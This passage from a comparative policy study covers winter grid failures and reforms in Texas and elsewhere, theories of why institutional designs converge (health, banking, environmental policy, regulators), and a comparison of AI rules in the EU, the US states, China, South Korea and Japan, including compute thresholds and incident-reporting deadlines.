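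Besides repairing what had broken, TVA adopted stricter design standards after 2022, an executive told the Times Free Press (*TVA makes upgrades to avoid future power outages*), and has since added insulation, permanent enclosures and electronic monitoring of the heating cables on its pipes. The largest gap in the rules is in the gas industry, where freeze protection for wells and pipelines is still voluntary in most of North America.

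### Later storms

Generation losses during winter storms have fallen by more than half since 2021 under both designs. In Texas, plants other than wind and solar lost more than 30,000 MW at the peak of the 2021 storm, but about 8,000 to 10,000 MW in each of three storms in 2024 and 2025. MISO lost about 21,000 MW in both 2021 and 2022 and about 9,000 MW in January 2025. No grid operator had to cut off customers for lack of generation in the January 2025 storms.

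Some of the fall in losses is luck, since no later storm was as severe in Texas as the one in 2021. Losses across the eastern and Texas grids together still reached 71,022 MW in January 2025. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) describes plant performance that winter as "consistent with historical performance", which is evidence against a large effect of the new standards. But Texas began its own inspections earlier, and the repairs there are on record, so in Texas there is more evidence for feedback than the fall in losses alone.

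A harder test came in January and February 2026. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no emergency alert and no systemwide outages in Texas, but cloud cover and closed schools and businesses kept demand below forecast. Grid operators elsewhere declared 26 energy emergencies, and the US Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders, two of them for Texas, to keep power available. NERC's chief executive called the episode "a near-miss event". National gas production fell by about 13% at its lowest point, compared with 16% in 2022 and 28% in 2021.

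FERC credited the better results partly to recommendations from earlier inquiries and to the winter standards, and asked for better demand forecasts. FERC and NERC wrote those recommendations and standards, so they are judging their own work. The emergency orders and transfers between regions also helped, and *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) gives transfers a key role alongside preparation. In November 2026, NERC still saw "serious reliability risks" for the coming winter, according to *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026).

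### State support inside electricity markets

Winter standards make existing plants more reliable, but the system also needs enough plants. Suppose a plant that runs only during shortages has fixed costs of $100,000 per MW a year and running costs of $100 per MWh. At a price of $9,000 per MWh, it earns $8,900 per MWh above its running costs, so it needs about 11 hours of shortage a year to break even. After the 2021 storm, Texas lowered its price cap to $5,000, which raises the break-even point to about 20 hours. Shortages might not occur for five years and then last for three days, and few banks will lend against such irregular income. Economists call this the *missing money* problem.

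Since 2021, the Texas legislature has set aside billions of dollars to encourage new gas plants, according to The Texas Tribune. The Texas Energy Fund, which voters approved in 2023, can lend developers up to 60% of a plant's cost for 20 years at 3% interest. On a $100 million plant, borrowing $60 million at 3% instead of 8% would save $3 million in interest in the first year.

Britain chose two other methods in its Energy Act of 2013. One was *capacity payments*, which reward plants for being available, as in PJM. The other was the *contract for difference*, in which a state-owned company guarantees a generator a fixed price for many years. If the contract price is £80 per MWh and the market price is £50, the company pays the generator the £30 difference. If the market price rises to £110, the generator pays the company £30. Britain uses these contracts for wind, solar and nuclear power.

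The European Union moved in the same direction with its 2024 electricity reform. It stopped treating capacity payments as a temporary exception and, from July 2027, requires new state price support for most wind, solar and nuclear plants to use these two-way contracts.

The result is a *hybrid market*, where firms still compete to sell electricity each day but state contracts, payments or loans heavily influence what they build. A contract for difference resembles traditional regulation in that the owner's income depends on a price fixed in advance and no longer follows the price of gas. But developers usually bid for these contracts, while a regulated utility recovers its own approved costs. Integrated utilities have moved less towards markets. In November 2022, several in the Southeast, including TVA and Duke, began trading spare power through an automated exchange, but they kept their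 plants and monopolies.

Plants can still freeze when their owners receive any of these payments. PJM had paid for capacity for years before December 2022, yet early on 24 December it lost another 1,400 MW of generation within five minutes and came close to cutting off customers.

### Learned, copied or forced

The timing suggests that each government was reacting to its own problem. Britain acted when old coal and nuclear plants were due to close and it wanted low-carbon replacements. Texas acted after its blackouts, and its officials now expect demand to rise steeply because of data centres and population growth. The EU acted after gas prices soared in 2022. In each case, investors had to pay large sums upfront for plants whose income was very uncertain, and the government took on part of the risk.

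Copying probably influenced the form of the reforms more in Europe than in Texas. Britain's contracts were a visible model for other European countries, and EU law now promotes harmonisation by making a similar contract the standard one. It is harder to show that governments learned from results. They could see that contracts attracted investment in wind farms, but had much less evidence that capacity payments prevented blackouts. The evidence of learning is stronger for winter protection, because federal inquiries traced failures to particular equipment and the new rules require owners to protect it.

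Texas had foreign and American models to choose from. After the storm, its regulators considered paying generators to be available during shortages, but they shelved the plan, and the state lent money instead. We would expect governments that solve the same investment problem independently to choose different policies in this way.

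## Which explanations fit the six cases

The last column of the table gives the strongest exception to the result beside it.

| Case | How far designs differed | What happened to outcomes | Strongest exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health system types | Widely, from competing insurers to regulated public services | Seven of eight types had similar average efficiency at one date; no evidence on change | The Baltic type scored 0.21, against an average of 0.61 for all countries |
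| Health spending and survival | Widely in the 1970s, less since | British and German life expectancy stayed alike; 13 rich countries moved in parallel | Americans spend far more and die younger |
| Financial supervisors | Widely | No design clearly did better; no evidence on change | Independent agencies had fewer bad loans |
| Bank capital | Little, at least on paper | No convergence; rich countries overtook most developing regions | Large banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier |
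| Electricity prices | Widely | Regulated and restructured states moved in parallel from 1997 to 2012 | In 2007 the gap was half as large again as in 1997 |
| Winter blackouts | Widely | Losses of generation fell by more than half under both designs after 2021 | Texans went without nearly 30 times as much electricity in 2021 as TVA's customers did in 2022 |

None of these cases clearly shows outcomes that started far apart and ended close together. Health spending comes closest, but only if the United States is excluded. Most of the similarity in the table comes from outcomes that moved in parallel or from differences that the data were too weak to detect. The explanations have to account for those patterns and for the exceptions.

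### Shared constraints

A shared constraint should change outcomes at about the same time everywhere. New treatments, higher incomes and rising wages changed health spending this way in all 14 countries.

Electricity prices fit less well. Gas prices rose and then fell in both groups of states, but the gap in electricity prices between the groups widened and then narrowed because the two designs pass on fuel costs differently. A study that begins and ends at the same gas price will find that electricity prices moved in parallel, even though the design affected them in between.

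Shared constraints explain why outcomes in different systems change in similar ways over time. They explain much less well why the systems differ at any given time, such as why the United States spends an unusually high share of GDP on health. The February 2021 storm shows the same limit over a few days. Texas and its neighbours faced the same cold front with similarly unprepared plants, but the neighbours could import far more power, which helped limit their blackouts.

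### Feedback

A simple model shows when feedback makes outcomes alike. Let *x* be an outcome that can be too high or too low, such as the share of GDP a country spends on health. Each period, the system closes a fraction *k* of the gap between *x* and a target *T*:

next *x* = *x* + *k*(*T* − *x*)

Systems A and B both have a target of 10. System A starts at 20 and closes half of its gap to the target each period. System B starts at 8 and closes a quarter of its gap. In the last two columns, an outside pressure, such as the arrival of expensive new drugs, adds 1 each period.

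| Period | A | B | A under pressure | B under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 8.5 | 16 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 14 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| Long run | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Without the pressure, the gap between the systems falls from 12 to about 1.3 in four periods, although neither copies the other and they correct themselves at different speeds. With the pressure, each system settles above 10, where its correction cancels the pressure. This happens when *k*(*x* − *T*) = 1, or *x* = *T* + 1/*k*, which gives 12 for A and 14 for B. A system that closed only 5% of its distance from *T* each period would settle at 30.

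In the columns with the pressure, the two systems are only 0.4 apart after four periods, and researchers who stopped there would report almost complete convergence. But B then passes A, and the gap grows again to 2.

Feedback makes outcomes similar only where the people running each system have similar targets, can see failures and can correct them strongly enough. The American health system has nothing like a common spending target, because no public authority decides how much private insurers should spend in total. The United States is also the clearest evidence against feedback as a general explanation. It had the highest spending and the lowest life expectancy of the 14 countries in 2000, and by the early 2020s it was further from the rest on both, although feedback should make the worst performers improve the most.

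Banking's main problem is poor visibility, because figures for bad loans and capital can both look healthy just before a crisis. Once banks fail, everyone can see it, but governments have drawn opposite lessons about whether central banks should supervise banks. In the model, this is like a system that can detect that it has missed its target but not which direction to move.

Feedback should work best for blackouts, because millions of people notice them at once and nobody wants them. But *k* was close to zero for ten years after the 2011 freeze, and rose only when regulators made winter protection compulsory.

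### Weak measurement

If weak data explain the similarity, it should fade as the data improve. That explanation is a serious possibility for health system types and financial supervisors, but nobody has yet repeated either comparison with much better data.

Something like that may have happened with electricity, where a comparison of matched utilities showed a price effect that did not appear in state averages. But California accounts for much of that effect, and the two sets of estimates are compatible for the years around 2012.

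Britain and Germany register practically every death, so weak measurement can't explain why their people live equally long. But equal lifespans don't prove that the two health systems are equally good, because a better system in one country could be making up for worse diets or more smoking there.

### Forty environmental policies

Environmental policy offers the best direct comparison of harmonisation, imitation and regulatory competition. In *Environmental Policy Convergence*, Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) compared 24 industrialised countries at four dates from 1970 to 2000. Experts in each country reported on 40 policies, such as limits on lead in petrol, protection of forests and targets for recycling glass. The researchers recorded whether each country had each policy and, where applicable, which instrument it used and how strict the setting was.

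They then scored how similar policies were in each of the 276 possible pairs of countries, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.04 in 1970 to 0.56 in 2000. In 2000, the average was 0.65 for having a policy at all, 0.61 for the instrument and only 0.33 for the setting. Holzinger and Knill's theory predicts this order.

To separate the mechanisms, they used a regression to explain how much each pair converged in each decade. The table gives the effects implied by their coefficients, in percentage points of similarity per decade. Each is the effect of raising the measure by one standard deviation, except for EU membership.

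| Mechanism | Measure | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | Both countries in the EU | 3.0 | At the 10% level |
| Harmonisation | Joining the same other institutions, weighted by how binding their rules are | 4.0 | At the 5% level |
| Transnational communication, including imitation | Belonging to the same institutions, weighted by how much their members interact and for how long | 3.6 | At the 5% level |
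| Regulatory competition | Trade between the two countries | 1.1 | No |
| Regulatory competition | Openness of both economies | 0.4 | No |

For scale, average similarity rose by 27 points in the 1990s alone. The regression also adjusts for domestic conditions such as culture, income, green parties and energy use. Of these, a shared culture, similar incomes and similar energy use were associated with more convergence. Holzinger and colleagues conclude that harmonisation and communication were about equally important and that competition had no visible effect.

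The evidence for separating harmonisation from communication is weaker than this suggests. Both measures are built from membership of largely the same international bodies. If they captured different mechanisms, joining bodies with binding rules should make countries alike mainly where a binding rule exists, and communication should matter most where none does. But the effect of joining is almost as strong for policies without a binding rule (0.48 per point) as for those with one (0.54), and communication has a significant effect only on policies with a binding rule. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that countries outside the EU copied its laws, which is plausible, but both measures may instead identify countries that are inclined to cooperate. EU membership fits the expected pattern better, with a large effect on policies that have a binding rule and none on the others.

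The size of the convergence also depends on how countries without a policy are counted. Holzinger and colleagues count two countries without a policy as dissimilar, because there is nothing to compare. In 1970 the average policy existed in only 11% of the countries, so nearly every pair scored close to zero. But two countries with no recycling target could equally be counted as alike. Holzinger and colleagues' published adoption figures imply that a pair of countries would then have matched on 84% of policies in 1970, 67% in 1990 and 73% in 2000. Countries would have grown less alike as the first few adopted policies, then somewhat more alike as others followed. Financial supervision similarly became more varied when a minority of countries copied a new model.

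Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009) used the same data in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?* to measure how far the strictness of limits converged. For the 21 policies with numerical settings, the average coefficient of variation fell only from 0.72 in 1990 to 0.68 in 2000, and it had been lower in 1970. A few outliers can dominate this measure. For carbon monoxide from cars, it jumped from 0.30 to 1.03 in the 1980s and fell to 0.27 in the 1990s, even though the limits in most countries moved steadily closer together.

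The same paper gives stronger evidence against a race to the bottom. Of 918 changes to 17 environmental limits between 1970 and 2005, 865 made the rules stricter. The 865 include countries' first limits, so the count exaggerates how often governments tightened existing ones, but only 53 changes loosened the rules.

Competition may have worked in less visible ways. Holzinger and colleagues point out that governments may agree on common standards because they fear being undercut, so competition causes harmonisation and then no longer shows up in the data. They also warn that governments could compete by enforcing strict laws weakly. Bank capital fits both suggestions fairly well. Governments agreed on common standards, then delayed them or granted temporary relief because they worried about competitiveness.

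Communication helped to spread policies, but its estimated effect on the spread of their exact settings was slightly negative. The study measured only what governments enacted, not pollution. Similarly, countries have been more consistent in adopting the Basel III bank rules than in defining capital.

### Why a common shock can look like imitation

Suppose 20 governments know nothing about one another. Each opens its electricity market when its own finances require it, and sets up a regulator soon afterwards. Two create regulators in the first year, four in the second and seven in the third. Among governments without a regulator, the chance of creating one rises from 10% (2 of 20) to 22% (4 of 18) and then 50% (7 of 14). The share of governments that already have one at the start of each year rises from zero to 10% and then 30%. A researcher would find that governments are more likely to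 create a regulator when more of the others have one, which is the same pattern that copying would produce.

Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, calls this "spurious diffusion" and tries to distinguish it from genuine diffusion. The study covers seven fields of regulation, from telecommunications to food safety, in 17 western European countries between about 1950 and 2002. Few of these countries had independent regulatory agencies in the early 1980s, and most of the agencies were created later. The statistical model estimates the chance that a country without an agency in a particular field would create one in a given year, adjusting for domestic pressures such as privatisation.

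All three kinds of cause seem to have mattered. Privatising a utility raised the estimated yearly chance of creating an agency from 4% to 14%. A 1997 EU directive on telecommunications raised it from 3% to 42% while member states were putting the directive into law. The directive required governments to separate regulation from ownership if they kept a large stake in the telephone company, as most did, but it did not require them to create an agency. Finally, the chance was 3% when a tenth of the possible agencies in related fields existed, 11% when half did and 33% when nine-tenths did.

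Gilardi interprets this last effect as emulation, in which governments adopt agencies because agencies have come to seem normal. Adjusting for privatisation and liberalisation makes a common shock a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out a shock that the model doesn't measure. The share of existing agencies rose almost continuously, so it would be correlated with anything else that rose over the same years, such as pressure from investors or advice from consultants. The effect also doesn't show whether a government copied others blindly or had seen agencies work well elsewhere.

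Evidence on the order of adoption, such as the delay between neighbouring countries' reforms of financial supervision, is more informative. Where governments probably copied each other, imitation explains why they chose similar supervisors, hospital payments or wind farm contracts, but none of the six cases shows that copying a design made results more alike.

Gilardi's study also contains some evidence for functional equivalents. Opening a utility to competition made a new agency much more likely in countries where a government could easily change the law, but hardly more likely where many parties or chambers could block a change. Investors in both groups of countries wanted to know that the rules would last. Some countries provided this assurance through an independent agency, and others through a parliament that could not easily change the law.

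### Commitment and capacity

Perhaps formal designs seem to matter little because researchers have been comparing the wrong institutions. *Institutional or Structural* (Holburn and Spiller, 2002) found no clear correlation between how countries restructured their electricity industries and whether the reforms succeeded, which mostly meant attracting private investment. More than 60 countries had reformed the industry since 1980. In the paper's examples, Argentina and Chile both attracted substantial investment in power lines, although only Argentina separated the lines from the power stations. Of 17 places with competitive wholesale markets, seven allowed one company to own both and ten prohibited it.

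Holburn and Spiller argue that it makes little difference whether the law prescribes a monopoly or a market, and that it matters more whether the government can credibly promise not to exploit investors. Suppose a power station needs $50 per MWh to repay what it cost to build, but only $30 to keep running. Once it is built, a government that wants votes can hold the price at $35, and the owner will keep running it because closing would lose even more money. Investors who foresee this won't build, or will build only what pays for itself quickly. The promise becomes credible if courts, fixed procedures or divided powers make it hard to break. Holburn and Spiller call such limits *regulatory governance*.

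They illustrate this with three places where wholesale prices caused a political storm at around the same time.

| | Britain | California | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Prices hardly fell in the 1990s although generation costs halved | Prices in May 2000 peaked at over nine times the previous May's peak | Prices reached 17 cents per kWh in April 2000, up from about 6 to 8 |
| Response | New trading rules after long consultation | The state bought power itself and kept retail prices down | The government reinterpreted the law so that distributors could not recover past losses |
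| Protection for companies | Two generators appealed against a new licence condition and won | Federal regulators shielded generators; utilities went to court | Little; judges depended on the legislature for reappointment, and the distributors did not sue |

The argument fits El Salvador better than California. California had independent courts and many checks on its government, yet its regulator left a price freeze in place and one of the largest utilities went bankrupt. Holburn and Spiller reply that the courts still offered a way to recover losses, and the other main utility sued and won a settlement in October 2001. But three cases can't show how much governance matters, and protecting investors is not the same as providing cheap or reliable electricity. Holburn and Spiller acknowledge that limits preventing a government from breaking its promises also make it slower to repair a bad market.

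Bonardi, Urbiztondo and Quélin (2008), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Convergence in Public Utilities*, tested a similar idea with data on *local loop unbundling*, a rule that makes the former telephone monopoly rent the line into each home to its competitors. The United States adopted it in 1996 and many countries followed, hoping for faster and cheaper internet access. The researchers measured how far each of 31 countries' share of unbundled lines was from the American share in 2003, and how much broadband over telephone lines grew in the next two years.

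After adjustment for income and the number of telephone lines, unbundling had no significant effect, but the quality of government did. The measure of government quality was an average of World Bank ratings for areas such as the rule of law and control of corruption, on a scale from 0 to 5. One extra point was associated with about three more broadband subscriptions per 100 people. The printed equation has a minus sign in front of this coefficient, apparently by mistake, since the text describes the relationship as positive.

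This supports the rival account less than it seems to. The estimate for unbundling is too imprecise to show that the rule was irrelevant. The 90% interval runs from practically no effect to a difference of about six or seven subscriptions per 100 people between the United States and the Czech Republic, where unbundling had hardly begun. Many countries' total growth was no larger than that. The higher figure would also mean that countries with less unbundling did better. The ratings of government are strongly correlated with income (0.8), so the regression can't separate their effects well. France Telecom, a former monopoly with an interest in the question, funded the work.

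The two countries that Bonardi and colleagues describe in detail suggest a narrower version of the argument. Austria adopted unbundling early, in 1997, but its new regulator could not make the old monopoly cooperate, and agreements with competitors took until about 2002. Finland had always had several telephone companies, which negotiated access among themselves with little help from the regulator. Between 2003 and 2005, broadband over telephone lines grew by about 11 subscriptions per 100 people in Finland and by 5 in Austria. Austria's rating for government quality was 4.1, higher than Germany's or France's, but a national average doesn't capture Austria's specific problem, which was an inexperienced regulator facing a strong company.

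The broad version, about credible promises, fits differences between rich and poor countries better than it fits most of the differences in the six cases. In 2008, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Australia and Canada all had independent courts and professional regulators, but Australia and Canada came through the crisis much better than the other three. The narrow version, about whether an organisation can do a particular job, fits the winter blackouts. El Paso Electric had much the same design in 2011 and 2021, but by 2021 it had spent the money to protect its plants.

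Neither version shows that institutions are unimportant, because courts, licensing procedures and a regulator's powers are formal institutions too. If Holburn and Spiller are right, studies that sort countries by industry structure or type of insurance will find small differences in outcomes between the groups and large ones within them, because they leave out the institutions that most affect outcomes.

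### Designs that disappeared

Most comparisons include only designs that some government still uses. Suppose five designs score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on some outcome where higher is better, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.2. If the government with the worst design abolishes it before researchers compare them, the remaining four have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Outcomes look better and more alike, although none of the remaining designs has improved.

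Electricity markets provide real examples. California created a power exchange and required its large utilities to buy there. By early 2001 the state was buying power directly from generators under long contracts, bypassing the exchange almost entirely. In Ukraine, repeated attempts to run a wholesale spot market failed after 1996, and most generators sold their power through separate deals instead. A study of only the markets still working ten years later would miss both cases and make wholesale markets look safer than they seemed to the governments that first tried them.

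Selection can also remove parts of a design. German sickness funds with assigned members, for example, no longer exist, so comparisons with today's Germany involve a repaired version of its design. This may be one reason the types of health system now look so similar.

But selection is much less reliable among governments than among firms. A company with high costs can go bankrupt, while a country can keep an expensive health system for decades, as the United States has. Britain's changes of bank supervisor suggest that governments also abandon designs for reasons that have little to do with performance.

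To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to list every design when it is adopted and follow all of them, including those that last only a few years. None of the studies behind the six cases did this. Their results therefore apply at most to designs that have survived long enough for someone to compare them. A government considering an untried design can't assume that the design would do about as well as those that survived.

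## AI rules in the European Union, the United States, China, South Korea and Japan

Most binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are only a few years old, so researchers can still follow institutional designs from the day governments adopt them. These designs differ a good deal. Some laws regulate ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, while others mainly regulate *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

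### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The Act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of the data used to train it. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, which enforces them through its AI Office, has only been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever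 is higher. For banned uses, the maximum is 7% or €35 million (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*).

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, to give the AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models when it releases them, and usually to let outside experts evaluate those models. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies some other way. Signing the code gives a company only limited legal protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that only official "harmonised standards" create a presumption that a company has complied. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

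Standards for high-risk systems are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in mid-2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council approved on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2028.

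Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave the EU more time. That seems fair for high-risk systems, where the main change was to the dates. But the amendment also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and added restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate deepfakes of people who have not consented, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, from the European research project ALFIE. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

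### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no general federal AI law, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It mainly addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

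Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply and how they protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

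SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk. It requires a company to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. But a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, and public criticism may then be the only pressure to improve it.

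SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to do so. New York's penalty clause has the same limit. But SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place. In November 2026 the attorney general took OpenAI to court, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

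The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes much the same duties as SB 53, but requires faster incident reports and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also register with an office in the state's financial regulator and pay its running costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November.

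The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, must see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that qualified auditors may be scarce, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers often have no auditing experience.

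Like California's law, New York's amended law requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risk. The company chooses the assessor and the scope of the work. The law does not require audits, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes it as requiring them too.

### The dispute over federal law

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to interstate commerce or federal policy. According to JD Supra, the order does not itself override any state law, since that would take further action by an agency or a court. A second order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

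Congress has considered several ways to override the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The two drafts would affect a frontier developer very differently, even though both would replace many state rules with one. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), thinks the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

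All three states have prepared for a federal standard by letting developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, once state regulators have approved it. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits. The states don't want Congress to override their laws, but California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

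### China

China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular online services. The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online content. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in August 2023.

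The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop models but don't offer them to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

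A technical document issued in 2024 explains how to test a model for the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination and violations of privacy, and starts with content that violates "core socialist values". The company needs a bank of questions that the model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% from the second. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

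Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the most serious violations can bring fines of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The authorities can also suspend a service, which could cost a large company far more.

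China still has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it covers both ordinary uses and the largest models. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care, recruitment or lending, need a plan for managing risks and a person to oversee the system. Developers of the most powerful systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

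South Korea's duties were in force in 2026, but companies risked little by breaking them. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry announced that it would impose none for at least the first year. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation.

Japan's AI promotion law, in full effect since September 2025, has no fines. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister to plan national AI policy, and it calls for companies to cooperate. When AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance. Voluntary government guidelines recommend that businesses assess risks. Japan's ordinary laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply to AI.

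### Five duties compared

The table covers the main AI laws and codes described above. "In force" refers to early December 2026.

| Duty | EU | US states | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | In force for the most powerful models; high-risk uses from December 2027 | In force in California; New York from January 2027 | In force for public services that could influence opinion | In force for the most powerful systems | Voluntary |
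| Published safety framework | Signatories of the code send a framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only if needed | In force in California; New York from January 2027; Illinois from January 2028 | None | None for the most powerful systems; results go to the ministry | None |
| Incident reporting | In force for the most powerful models | In force in California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | In force for illegal content and for serious cybersecurity incidents | Companies need a way to respond, but have no fixed deadline for reporting | None |
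| Independent audit | Outside evaluation of most of the powerful models under the code; outside checks of some high-risk systems later | Illinois from January 2028 | None; the authorities review filings | None | None |
| Content labelling | In force since August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems | Not in the three frontier laws; a separate California law was due to start in August 2026 | In force since September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | None |

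Risk assessment is the most common duty, and independent auditing is the rarest. Among the governments in the table, only Illinois has enacted a requirement for independent audits of frontier developers' compliance, and it has not yet taken effect. The regimes would look more alike in a comparison of enacted laws than in a comparison of the duties companies must meet today.

Penalties differ even more than duties. If a frontier developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion broke its reporting duty once, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, California and New York could fine it up to $1 million, and Japan could not fine it at all. It is unclear whether the EU would ever impose the maximum, because the Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

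### Which models count as the most powerful

The EU, the US states and South Korea all decide whether a model needs extra rules based on the amount of computation used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and South Korea adds further conditions.

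A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a short piece of text). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is well above the EU's threshold but below the others. If the developer uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model then also counts as a frontier model in the US states, because their laws include later training in the total.

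Computing power is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because a more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with less of it. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as especially risky, and by letting providers argue that a model above it is not. California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027.

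China's rules have no such threshold. They can require a security assessment for a small model that answers political questions for millions of people, but not for a far more powerful model used only in a laboratory.

### How fast developers must report an incident

California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

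The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets four deadlines for these reports: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that someone has died as a result. It must notify New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, the EU's AI Office by 11 March, and California by 16 March.

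But the definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. The table applies each set of rules to four cases with no further danger to life.

| What the developer discovers | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lost control of a model, and someone died | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Thieves copied the model's weights, but nobody was hurt | No duty | No duty | 5 days |
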